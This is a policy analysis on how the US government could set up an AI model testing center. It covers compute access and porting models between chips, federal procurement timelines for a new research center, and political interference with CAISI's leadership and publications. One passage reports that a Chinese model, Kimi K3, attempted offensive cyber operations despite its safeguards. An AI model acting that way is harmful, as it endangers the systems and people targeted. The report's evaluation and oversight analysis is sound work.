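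Engineers who have split a model across 72 closely linked GPUs may have to split it differently to run it on a machine that links only eight at high speed. If the new chips don't support the model's number format, the engineers must also convert the weights, which can change the model's answers slightly.

A model can run on different kinds of chips, but moving it between them can introduce errors. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and in September 2025 it reported that a configuration error on its Google-chip servers had made Claude occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. If experienced engineers can make that mistake with their own model, a laboratory porting it in a hurry could easily make a subtler one and conclude that the model is less capable than it is.

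Testers can check whether a model behaves the same on the laboratory's servers as on the developer's by asking it the same questions on each and comparing the answers and the probabilities it assigned to each next token. They should also check that they have the software that normally surrounds the model, such as tools for searching files or managing long tasks, because an agent without its usual tools may fail a test that the commercial product would pass.

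A two-week port would use up almost half the access period under Executive Order 14409. Porting a model makes more sense when the developer has already adapted it to the same chips, or when the laboratory expects to test several versions over a year or more.

### What testers use in practice

Most outside testers use the developer's interface to test closed models. UK AISI's testing software, Inspect, can send the same questions to many companies' interfaces or to a model on the tester's own machine. Testers can run open-weight models on GPUs rented from a cloud company, and neither method requires a national laboratory.

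Developers often give outside testers free credits to use their models, and METR has received some. A government tester could afford the $50,000 test described above, so accepting credits would create a small but avoidable conflict of interest. Cloud companies also donate computing. For example, Amazon's cloud business contributed credits to a UK AISI program that funds outside research on controlling AI.

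UK AISI has also used a national supercomputer, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol. It has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips and cost about £225 million, and the full machine opened in July 2025. When the British government launched the institute, it promised priority access to the national AI research computers, including Isambard-AI.

Isambard-AI is more convenient for AI research than Frontier because its Nvidia chips support 8-bit numbers. UK AISI can use such a machine to study and retrain open models and to train small ones, while testing closed models through their developers. UK AISI doesn't run the machine or employ the university's staff. It has access because of a government decision about priority, and the US government could make the same decision for CAISSI.

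### Where a laboratory's machines help

A national laboratory's supercomputer offers little advantage for routine tests of a finished model. The developer's interface is faster to set up and provides the model as customers will use it. For open-weight models, renting GPUs is usually simplest, unless a laboratory service already has the model loaded.

The laboratories are more useful for experiments on a model's internals and for training many small models. Researchers can plan that work months ahead and run it in batches, and using several hundred GPUs for a few weeks would be a small job on a large machine. However, researchers would lose some time adapting their software to AMD or Intel chips, so free computing isn't always cheaper than renting an Nvidia cluster.

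The laboratories have their clearest advantage in classified testing, because they already have secure buildings and cleared staff. A few servers with recent chips, approved for classified work, would be enough to run most models, so evaluators don't need a classified system on the scale of El Capitan.

### Access by agreement

CAISSI could get any of this without becoming part of a laboratory. The Economy Act of 1932 lets one federal agency buy services from another, and the national laboratories regularly do paid work for agencies other than the Energy Department. The CAISI+ memo recommends using NIST's existing relationships with the laboratories to get interim access to classified computers within six months. It also suggests working with the National Strategic Computing Reserve, a pilot program, on extra capacity for an AI crisis.

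An agreement would be useful only if it reserved machines for testing instead of just adding CAISSI to the queue. Reserving 16 Lux nodes, or 128 GPUs, would use about 4% of the 3.5 million node-hours OLCF expects to provide each year, and reserving 64 nodes would use about 16%. Other users could run short jobs on the reserved nodes between tests if they accepted that an urgent evaluation could interrupt them.

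Half of Lux already belongs to the Genesis Mission. Since NIST takes part in the mission, CAISSI could ask for some of that share, though the Energy Department might reasonably put its own researchers first.

A new center at Commerce would need the same kind of agreement and would have no better claim to the machines than CAISI has. A center inside Oak Ridge or Argonne would have colleagues on site who knew how to port a model, which could save weeks. But it would still have to compete for time, because the Energy Department's programs, not the laboratory's staff, decide how to use most of these computers.

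## How long it takes to create a center

NIST took 17 months to create its cybersecurity center, from the first public notice in April 2013 to the award of the contract in September 2014. At that pace, if Commerce published a notice for an AI center in December 2026, the center would have an operator in about May 2028. The operator would then have to hire staff before it could begin testing.

### The steps in order

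The table shows the steps to create a new FFRDC at Commerce. Federal rules set the 90-day notice, a statute sets the 100-day limit on protests, and the time to choose an operator is based on NIST's experience. The other times are rough estimates.

| Step | Likely time | What could slow it down |
|---|---|---|
| Show that no existing source would do | Two to six months, before any notice | Firms and existing centers that want the work |
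| Show that the government can judge the work | At the same time | Too few experts at CAISSI |
| Publish a notice and collect comments | At least 90 days | Objections that need a reply |
| Notify the White House science office | Days | A longer review by White House budget officials |
| Choose an operator | Six to nine months | Late documents, many questions from bidders |
| Write the sponsoring agreement | During the competition | Disputes over outside work or ownership of equipment |
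| Award the contract | Immediate, or up to 100 days more after a protest | A lawsuit |
| Hire a first team | Three to nine months | Competition from AI companies |
| Obtain clearances | About eight months for Top Secret | Staff with foreign ties |
| Find buildings | A few months for offices, a year or two for secure rooms | Construction |

Opponents have their best chance to slow a center down at the first step. Some commenters thought existing firms or centers could do the cybersecurity center's work, one warned of cost risks and criticism from Congress, and two found the center's mission unclear. Most of the response, though, was about the planned contract, the main subject of 73 further comments and questions that NIST received from 43 commenters. An AI center would probably meet more opposition, because private evaluation firms hope that Congress will make them the main testers.

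The second step depends on CAISSI, which wasn't hiring this autumn. The rules set no minimum number of experts, so Commerce could probably claim to meet the requirement with a small team, though a weak team would cause problems later.

Federal rules used to require three notices over 90 days. The rewritten rule in *FAR Overhaul* requires only one, at least 90 days before the contract action. The Department of Commerce's *Class Deviation from the Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2025) adopted all 53 rewritten parts of the regulation on December 19, 2025, so the new rule applies there. The change reduces paperwork but saves little time. NIST published its three notices over 85 days, on April 22, June 21 and July 16, 2013, and then took another 14 months to award the contract.

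The Federation of American Scientists adds that the Office of Federal Procurement Policy must review the plan. The rewritten rule mentions only notifying the White House science office, which doesn't have to approve anything. But the procurement office is part of the White House budget office, which would have a say over the center's funding anyway. Congress also has to fund the center, and agencies generally can't start new programs under a temporary spending bill.

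### Choosing an operator

NIST (2013) planned to invite bids that fall but was late. It published parts of a draft request for proposals in December, and on February 20, 2014, it expected to issue the final request in about 16 days (NIST, 2014). The award came roughly six and a half months after that. Carnegie Mellon won the Software Engineering Institute seven months after the Defense Department asked for bids, so six or seven months from request to award seems normal for such a competition.

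NIST took longer than that, nearly eight months, to go from its third notice to its final request for proposals. A better-prepared department could avoid most of this delay. If Commerce published a notice now, had its request ready in March 2027 and took as long as NIST did to choose a winner, it could award the contract in late September 2027, about ten months from now. That is probably close to the best case for an open competition.

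Competitions for larger centers take more work. Gallo reports a 2009 Energy Department estimate that holding a competition for a laboratory contract took about 18 months of staff time and that contractors spent $3-5 million preparing each bid. A bid for an AI center should cost much less, but even a tenth of that would be a lot for a small evaluation nonprofit. Large operators like MITRE would therefore have an advantage unrelated to their knowledge of AI.

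A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which has 100 days to decide. If the bidder files quickly, the agency must normally suspend work on the contract until GAO decides. If GAO upholds the protest, the agency may have to judge the bids again. A bidder can also sue in the Court of Federal Claims, which has no such deadline. The SBA Office of Advocacy says rules proposed in June 2026 would update the protest process, but Congress set the 100-day limit by law. NIST's contract with MITRE could last 25 years, so a losing bidder for a similar contract would have good reason to protest.

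### From the award to the first useful result

MITRE had an easy start in 2014 because the host center was already more than two years old and NIST placed the first three orders along with the contract. Even so, the host center did not publish its first draft practice guide until July 2015, ten months after the award and 27 months after the first notice.

An AI center whose contract was awarded in May 2028 might have a first team by the end of that year. It could probably publish an unclassified test in late 2028 or early 2029 if it could borrow computers and developers gave it access. Classified work would start later unless the operator already had cleared staff it could transfer. A protest that used the full 100 days could delay all of this by more than three months.

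Developers would release many models in that time. In the second half of 2025 alone, four American companies released at least nine:

- xAI released Grok 4 and Grok 4.1.
- OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.
- Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.
- Google released Gemini 3 Pro.

Some of these were modest updates, but a tester would have wanted to check each one. At that rate, about 25 models would come out during the 17 months it took NIST to get from notice to award. A center founded now can't help with the models that worry officials today. Its supporters have to argue that the government will still lack testing capacity in 2029. That seems likely, but it depends on what Congress does with CAISI before then.

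### The Homeland Security centers

The Homeland Security Act of November 2002 explicitly allowed the Department of Homeland Security to create federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). The department created its first, the Homeland Security Institute, 17 months later, in April 2004. During that time, officials were also setting up the department itself, which the same act had created.

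Congress had also given the institute an expiry date, which was eventually set at five years after it opened. On April 3, 2008, the department announced that it would establish a successor, the Homeland Security Systems Engineering and Development Institute, and in 2009 it chose MITRE to run it.

The Federation of American Scientists concludes from this case that going from a notice of intent to full operation takes 12 to 18 months. That looks optimistic, because NIST needed 17 months just to award a contract. The Federation's two-year target for its National AI Laboratory is more realistic if the target is a center with some staff and a first project.

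### The bar on new defense centers

The Defense Department couldn't create an AI center even if it moved quickly. Every year since 1993, according to Gallo, Congress has used the department's funding law to bar it from establishing new FFRDCs. The ban also covers separate new centers run by organizations that already have one, so the department couldn't ask MITRE to open an AI center instead.

The ban doesn't stop Commerce or the Energy Department from founding a center. To help pay for running one, the Defense Department would first have to send Congress a report and wait 60 days. It can also give AI work to its ten existing centers, or set up a university-affiliated research center after a review and a competition.

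The Defense Department's existing centers, however, have little room under the congressional limit on staff-years. Officials told GAO that demand was well above the limit, so some work waited until later years. Under Liu's plan to use four of these centers as assessors, the Defense Department would order the tests, and AI testing would have to compete with weapons projects for staff-years. The limit doesn't apply to work for other agencies, so Commerce could order the same tests from the same centers if the Defense Department agreed and the centers could find enough staff.

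### How quickly the government institutes started

Britain and the United States set up testing offices inside government faster than NIST set up its center. UK AISI began as a taskforce, so its time in the table starts from the taskforce's announcement.

| Milestone | US AI Safety Institute | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | November 2023 | April 2023 |
| First head | February 2024 | June 2023 |
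| First agreement with developers | August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI | June 2023, a promise of early access from three companies |
| First published model tests | November 2024 | May 2024 |
| Announcement to first published tests | About 12 months | About 13 months |

Both offices published results in less time than NIST took to choose MITRE. They could start with existing civil servants, and they didn't have to hold a competition to choose an operator or prove that nobody else could do the work.

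The two offices were slow at different stages. The American institute waited ten months for its first agreements, but less than three months later it published a joint test with UK AISI of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The British taskforce obtained promises of access within two months but took another 11 months to publish results. A new center would have to get through both stages. CAISI's existing agreements with developers would help, but developers might insist on new terms before letting a contractor's staff see their models.

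The American institute started quickly but still lost staff later. Speed is a good reason to give urgent work to an existing office, but it doesn't determine who should do the work ten years from now.

### Four shortcuts

The fastest route is to place a task order with an existing center. If NIST ordered cyber tests from MITRE, work could probably begin within two to four months. The Software Engineering Institute's quick response to the Morris worm also relied on a contract that was already in place. Rivals can generally protest a civilian agency's task order only if it is worth more than $10 million or goes beyond the contract. MITRE's one-year AI order was worth $9.9 million, just below that threshold.

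Using another department's center takes more paperwork. An agency that isn't the sponsor has to document that it considered private firms, and often has to justify the purchase under the Economy Act. The agency can instead contract with the center directly if the sponsor allows it, but then it must follow the ordinary competition rules.

A new division in a national laboratory would take somewhat longer, perhaps six months to a year, because the laboratory would have to recruit a team or move people from other projects. But if AI testing fit the laboratory's existing mission, the Energy Department could skip the steps needed to found a new center.

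A small pilot would be easier to staff than a full center, because it would need a few dozen people rather than several hundred. But if the prototype that the Federation of American Scientists proposes were itself a new FFRDC, Commerce would still have to give notice, prove the need and choose an operator, as it would for a large one. Setting up the pilot as a task order would be much faster.

Congress could also create the center by statute. The rewritten rule drops the notice when a law requires the center, which saves up to 90 days, and Congress could save more time by naming the operator. But it would have to pass the law first, and none of the main AI bills now before it would create such a center. Commerce can already skip the competition under the exemption for FFRDCs. That wouldn't be unusual, since roughly 45% of federal contract dollars in fiscal 2025 were awarded without competition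 or after only one offer, according to a proposed rule in the Federal Register. But skipping the competition would be a poor way to choose an operator for an organization that might last for decades.

Only the task order and the laboratory division are likely to provide more testing in 2027. Commerce could use either one while it prepares a new center.

### Buying work once the center exists

Federal purchasing still slows a center after it opens, because its sponsor has to issue a task order for each piece of work. The center might wait weeks for permission to start work on a new model, while an AI company can move staff to it the same day.

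Oversight can add to the wait. Gallo cites a 2013 report in which three think tanks, including the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, complained that Energy Department officials approved and double-checked decisions that laboratory managers should have made themselves. The think tanks said this considerably delayed routine business. The department had reasons to watch closely, since mishandled classified data and a laser accident had shut Los Alamos for seven months in 2004, at a cost of $370 million. An AI center that held model weights would probably face similar supervision after a serious mistake.

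The center would have more freedom in its own purchases, such as renting GPUs, because a contractor doesn't have to run each purchase as a federal competition. But Schwabe's *FAR Part 35* (2025), a comparison of the old and new rules, notes that some contracts require a federal official to approve certain subcontracts in advance, and a large computing order could easily be one of those subcontracts. The FAR Council expects its rewritten rules to shorten the time between solicitation and award, which would help CAISSI at least as much as a center.

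A sponsor could avoid much of the delay by ordering a "level of effort", meaning a fixed amount of researchers' time and a report on the results, instead of a particular test. For example, NIST could pay for 20 evaluators for a year, agree in advance on the kinds of tests they would run, and send them new models as they came out. NIST would still pay for them in months when no developer supplied a model, but they could use that time to improve their tests.

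## Political control, independence and oversight

Politicians who fund AI tests will sometimes dislike the results. Some people would therefore make testers independent of ministers, so that nobody in office can suppress a report showing that a favored company's new model helps people make pathogens. Others think a report does little good unless someone with power acts on it. A minister can order agencies to respond, answer to the legislature for mistakes, and gain access to companies and foreign governments that might ignore a laboratory director.

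CAISSI and UK AISI both work under ministers, but they have fared very differently.

### CAISSI loses two directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to run CAISI, then dropped Burns within days. According to The Daily Signal, Burns was still onboarding, and a Commerce official said only that the department had decided to go in a different direction. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House intervened on Burns's fourth day, and that people attributed this partly to the White House's hostility toward Anthropic, which was refusing to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also blames Burns's ties to the company. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone so recently at Anthropic would struggle to judge its models fairly,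 but they could have kept Burns out of the testing of those models.

The replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. In a May statement quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), Fall called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding frontier AI. He resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director also became acting head of CAISI. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) cites reports that the White House ousted both directors. Other accounts say Fall resigned, so the claim that he was ousted is doubtful.

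### The pause in publishing

CAISI's May 5 announcement of its new agreements with developers disappeared from its website within days. A source told Axios that staff got no explanation for the order to remove it (*AI executive action stalled by infighting*, 2026). According to *‘It feels like early COVID’*, Gold's August report for CNN, the White House said the announcement would conflict with an executive order that President Trump planned to sign. Officials also told CAISI to stop communicating with the public and kept it out of interagency meetings.

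Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials directed CAISI in June to pause public reports on its model reviews while the administration implemented Executive Order 14409. A short pause made some sense, because the order had just created a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities and officials may have wanted to settle what was secret before CAISI published more. But that process covers only cyber capabilities, and the Associated Press still reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing.

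The pause had exceptions. On July 17 NIST released *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), in which CAISI judged that the Chinese model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. That month CAISI and UK AISI published a preliminary assessment of another Chinese model, Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Both reports covered foreign models, which American companies and agencies probably use less than American ones. In late November NIST still listed the GLM-5.2 assessment under news on CAISI's main page.

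Khanna says that CAISI's reports on Chinese models stopped including findings on whether the models repeat Chinese government propaganda, although the administration's own AI Action Plan told CAISI to study this and publish as appropriate. The change is hard to explain as a favor to American companies, which would have gained from such findings.

Senator Budd, a Republican, also objected to the pause. In a June letter, he asked two White House officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). He argued that open findings help American researchers and that CAISI's public reports had helped businesses avoid insecure Chinese models.

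### Closer to the White House

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI around April, according to a report in The Information that Reuters relayed in October. They were Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. The administration planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said coordination problems with Commerce had shown that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes decisions on AI.

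The official had a point, because being part of Commerce had brought CAISI little influence. In June, the department's export controls took two Anthropic models offline. CAISI had reportedly tested the technology days earlier and officials had briefed Fall, but Transformer found that this seemed to have little effect on the outcome, which depended on a struggle among presidential aides, cabinet members and business leaders. NDTV reports that the White House also left CAISI out of its GOLD EAGLE cybersecurity program in July, although the Commerce Department took part.

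Supporters of the move told the Associated Press that working closer to the president could bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics feared that officials would change or mute its findings to please the technology industry. The White House didn't answer the AP's specific questions about CAISSI. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a test result, but so few reports come out that outsiders would have trouble noticing if someone had.

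By November the extra money hadn't appeared, and the Associated Press still put the office's allocation at $10 million a year. Transformer reported that the office also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. CNN put CAISI's staff at roughly 30.

Two former officials described the new reporting line as informal, which is a problem whatever one's view of ministers. Kratsios and Cairncross both hold posts that require Senate confirmation, so Congress can question them. But Commerce is still legally responsible for the office, and each side can blame the other for stopping a report. IFP wants the White House to specify which agency does what.

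### How British ministers have used UK AISI

UK AISI has no legal existence separate from its department, and the technology secretary answers to Parliament for its work.

Ministers helped UK AISI gain access and influence. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first promises of early access to models in June 2023, and in November he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park where the United States and China signed the same declaration on AI risks. The institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became interim director. Transformer credits UK AISI with more influence across government than CAISI has.

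UK AISI publishes research papers, reports and its testing software. When it published its first model tests in May 2024, it identified the models only by color, which protected the developers but kept customers from knowing which models had been tested. Developers now name UK AISI in their own documents. Transformer notes that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. Companies decide which results to include in these documents, but once they publish a result, a minister can't easily suppress it.

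British ministers have also changed the institute's name and priorities without needing a vote in Parliament. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, the government said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and gave it a new team on criminal misuse. Three months earlier, Kyle had promised a law to make the institute an arm's-length body, but Britain still has no such law.

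Britain's institute shows that an office under a minister can be well funded, influential and fairly open. But it has mostly worked for governments that were proud of it, so its record doesn't show what would happen under a minister who wanted to hide a result. CAISI had a similar legal position and got very different treatment, so the politicians in charge probably matter more than an office's formal place in government.

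### What a sponsor could still do

A commerce secretary couldn't fire a center's researchers, because they would work for its operator. This would protect the researchers, but it wouldn't have prevented much of what happened to CAISI.

| What happened at CAISSI in 2026 | Could a sponsor do the same to a center? |
|---|---|
| A new head lost the job within days | Not directly, because the operator hires the director. But the contract can require the sponsor's approval, as it does at Energy Department laboratories |
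| An announcement came off the website | Yes, on the sponsor's site. On the operator's site, it depends on the contract |
| Public reports stopped | Yes, if the contract requires the sponsor's approval before publication |
| Officials kept staff out of meetings | Yes, easily, since contractors attend by invitation |
| Senior staff got new bosses | The researchers would keep their managers, but new officials could assign their work |

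The sponsor can also stop ordering work or decline to renew the agreement after five years. Most of these steps would attract less attention than dismissing a director. A center whose task orders ran out might shrink for a year before anyone outside noticed.

### When sponsors disliked the work

The clearest case of a withheld report involves the Arroyo Center, an FFRDC that RAND runs for the Army. In 2005 its researchers gave the Army a study of planning for postwar Iraq that criticized the White House, the Defense Department and other parts of the government. They had also written an unclassified version for public debate, but the Army didn't release it. In February 2008 The New York Times reported that some officers had worried about the reaction of Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld's office, while the Army said the study went beyond its request. RAND published a version later that year.

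The researchers kept their jobs and their findings, but the Army withheld those findings from the public during the years when they would have been most useful. A three-year delay would make a report on an AI model worthless to anyone deciding whether to use the model.

A sponsor can target a whole center. In December 2025 the White House budget director announced that the National Science Foundation would break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research, an FFRDC in Colorado run by a consortium of universities, and called the center a source of "climate alarmism". Officials could do this without dismissing any scientists, by planning to move the work elsewhere.

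Congress can protect a center from the executive branch. The Trump administration's budget for fiscal 2018 proposed closing the National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center, a Homeland Security FFRDC in Maryland that studies biological threats, but Congress kept funding it. Congress can also put pressure on a center. In 1958, the press reported on a RAND book about how defeated countries surrender, which dealt mostly with the Second World War. The Senate then voted 88 to 2 to ban federal spending on studies of how the United States might surrender.

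Funding can also run short without a political motive. MITRE runs the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures program, which gives software flaws standard identification numbers, through a center sponsored by Homeland Security. In April 2025, MITRE warned the program's board in a letter that funding would expire the next day. The letter became public, security experts protested, and the government extended the contract at the last moment. *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA's role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan to secure the program in the annual defense bill after this "contracting fiasco". A public outcry would have been unlikely if only a few cleared officials had used MITRE's work.

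Having another possible customer also helps protect a center if its sponsor withdraws. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, isn't an FFRDC, but MITRE managed it under a Defense Department contract. When the department ended that arrangement in 2019, the National Nuclear Security Administration took over as JASON's main customer. An AI center would be better protected if its agreement let Homeland Security or the Energy Department order work without Commerce being able to veto each request.

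### Too little oversight and too much

A loosely supervised contractor can also do serious harm, and Los Alamos is the usual example. Gallo recounts that two hard drives went missing there in 2000. Failures involving classified data and lasers shut the laboratory in 2004. A 2016 investigation found that it had mishandled hazardous waste, and nine workers were hurt during maintenance of an electrical substation.

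The Energy Department had meanwhile punished the operator, the University of California, which had run Los Alamos alone since 1943. The department put the contract up for competition, and a consortium that included the university took over in 2006. The later failures happened under that consortium, which lost the contract in 2018. The department could replace the operator without closing the laboratory, but the first replacement didn't fix the laboratory's problems.

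GAO has listed the department's contract management as a high-risk area since the early 1990s. Since 2009 the listing has covered only major contracts and projects in two parts of the department, one of which is the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees Los Alamos. Since 2002 the department has shifted from checking individual decisions toward "contractor assurance systems", in which a laboratory monitors itself and officials review what it reports. In 2013 the National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises on government management, urged caution because some of these systems were less mature than others and the department needed to verify that they could catch problems early.

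The think tanks that accused the department of micromanagement that year wanted it to supervise the laboratories less. They pointed to hundreds of federal employees stationed there as supervisors. They thought that when a laboratory failed, the department should penalize it or fire its operator instead of adding rules for all the others.

An AI center's sponsor could oversee security more closely than research. The theft of model weights cannot be undone, so officials should inspect security themselves rather than wait for the operator's reports. A poor choice of test method does less damage, and other researchers can catch it, so officials could judge the results and leave the choice of methods to the center.

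Sponsors often know little about how well their centers perform. In its 2022 review, GAO noted that the Defense Department's oversight office lacked yearly data from sponsors. GAO argued that this data could help the office spot duplicate work and move money to better uses, and recommended requiring sponsors to supply it.

In 2024 GAO found that Homeland Security's process for coordinating research might miss some projects its agencies ordered from its centers, which could lead to unnecessary overlap. The department also judged the centers partly by surveying the officials who used their work, but the responses were incomplete and the department didn't fully analyze the written comments. Even a complete survey would be a bad way to judge an AI tester, because an agency that had already chosen a model might give low marks to a center that failed that model.

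The staff-year caps that help contain mission drift can also affect independence. Congress sets the total for defense centers, and the Defense Department divides it among them. The Defense Business Board, an advisory group, found it unclear how carefully the department does this. An official who disliked one center's findings could give it a smaller share without canceling anything.

### Rules that would protect results

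Congress could require publication, as it already does for NIST's investigations of building disasters. Under the National Construction Safety Team Act of 2002, NIST's teams must issue a public report within 90 days of finishing an investigation. The act also bars the use of those reports in lawsuits for damages, which makes it easier for companies to cooperate.

An AI version could require an unclassified summary within 60 days of a test, or on the day the developer releases the model, if later. Officials could remove classified details and trade secrets but would have to tell Congress in writing what kind of information they removed and why. The same law could cover CAISSI and a center. A promise in a sponsoring agreement would be weaker, since the sponsor and operator could change it between themselves.

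A legal duty to report doesn't guarantee an evaluation office enough staff to do its work. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who checks whether new weapons work, must by law report to Congress every year. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 46 people, about half its previous size, but the annual report is still required.

Giving CAISSI's director a fixed term would probably achieve less. In August 2025, hours after a weak jobs report, President Trump fired the commissioner of labor statistics, who had more than two years left in a four-year term. The Supreme Court has also let the president remove members of several boards despite Congress's attempts to protect them. A center's director would be safer, because the operator could offer a five-year contract that no president could cancel. The contract would offer little protection, though,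 unless the sponsor gave up any right to demand the director's removal, except for misconduct or a security breach.

Multi-year funding would make it harder for officials to punish testers quietly. Congress can appropriate funds that stay available for several years, and a sponsor can commit some of them to a center in advance. The government can still end most contracts when it likes, but it must then pay the contractor's wind-down costs, so an official would have to decide openly to end the contract instead of letting the money lapse. CAISI's two-year loan gave it some extra money but no lasting security.

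An outside board's independence depends on who can dismiss its members. AIP's *The Week of April 27, 2026* (2026) reports that the president fired the entire National Science Board in April 2026, although the law requires the board to exist. A president couldn't fire the trustees of a university or nonprofit that ran a center. This is one of the few safeguards an FFRDC gets from its legal form. Those trustees would still want the contract renewed, so GAO, which works for Congress, would be a useful second reviewer for either kind of organization.

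The House Science Committee's bill would put CAISSI into law, which Transformer argues would make the office harder for a hostile administration to eliminate. The bill also calls for a study of moving CAISSI out of NIST. Some lawmakers have considered moving it to the Energy, Defense or State Department, because Commerce's main job of promoting economic growth could conflict with safety. But by most accounts, White House officials gave the orders in May and June, and they could give the same orders to any of those departments.

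Sharing results with an institution that the same officials don't control might work better. UK AISI took part in the July tests of Kimi K3, so it had the findings, and an American official who wanted to suppress them would have needed Britain's cooperation. A standing agreement could let either institute publish unclassified joint results after a set period. Developers would have to accept this when they gave access to an unreleased model, and some would probably refuse.
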